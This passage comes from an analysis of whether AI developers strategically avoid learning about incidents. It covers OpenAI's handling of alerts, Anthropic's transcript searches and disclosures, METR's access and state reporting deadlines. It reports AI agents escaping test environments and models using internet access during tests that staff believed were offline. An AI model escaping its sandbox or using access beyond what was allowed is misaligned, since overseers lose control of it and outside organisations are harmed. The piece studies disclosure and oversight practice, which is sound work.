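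None of this establishes a motive. OpenAI's responders investigated both early alerts. After the second, they took the server offline, blocked the flaws they knew about and told the software's maker the next day. They treated the episode as a security fault in the software and did not recognise it as a warning about the models. OpenAI says such behaviour does not fit neatly into existing categories of safety or security incident, so no single team was clearly responsible for it. Poor communication had a similar effect at Twitter, Booking.com and First American. Anthropic's unread transcripts also have an ordinary explanation, because staff who believe a test has no internet access have little reason to check whether a model used it.

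The evidence against strategic ignorance is more direct. The firm in the running example has little reason to look for harm that outsiders will probably never find. Anthropic was in a similar position in July, since the organisations it reached had noticed nothing. It searched anyway, told the victims and published the results. When it found that the first search had missed an incident, it ran another that covered more than 3,000 times as many transcripts. It also agreed to let METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let its employees share confidential information with METR's investigators. OpenAI published the warnings its staff had seen in May and June, which Hugging Face could not have known about.

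But these searches came after OpenAI had disclosed its agents' escape, a highly public incident that gave any developer running similar tests a specific reason to suspect a problem. A developer that didn't look would have seemed much worse if somebody else had found the problem later. Anthropic could also gain from the comparison, and its July post listed several ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's. This evidence also covers only developers that searched and published, since a developer that never checked its transcripts would have had nothing to disclose.

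Openness has also had drawbacks. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting stays mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that do not. Wijk and colleagues write that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

The state deadlines probably had little influence either way. If the incidents were not reportable, a developer had no deadline to avoid by staying ignorant, and its voluntary searches do not show what it would do if finding an incident triggered a 72-hour deadline. New York's and Illinois's deadlines begin to apply in January 2027, and OpenAI is expanding its monitoring just before then. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and expects them to pause the activity if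 they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This will produce many more dated records of what its staff knew, which suggests that avoiding awareness is not the company's main concern.
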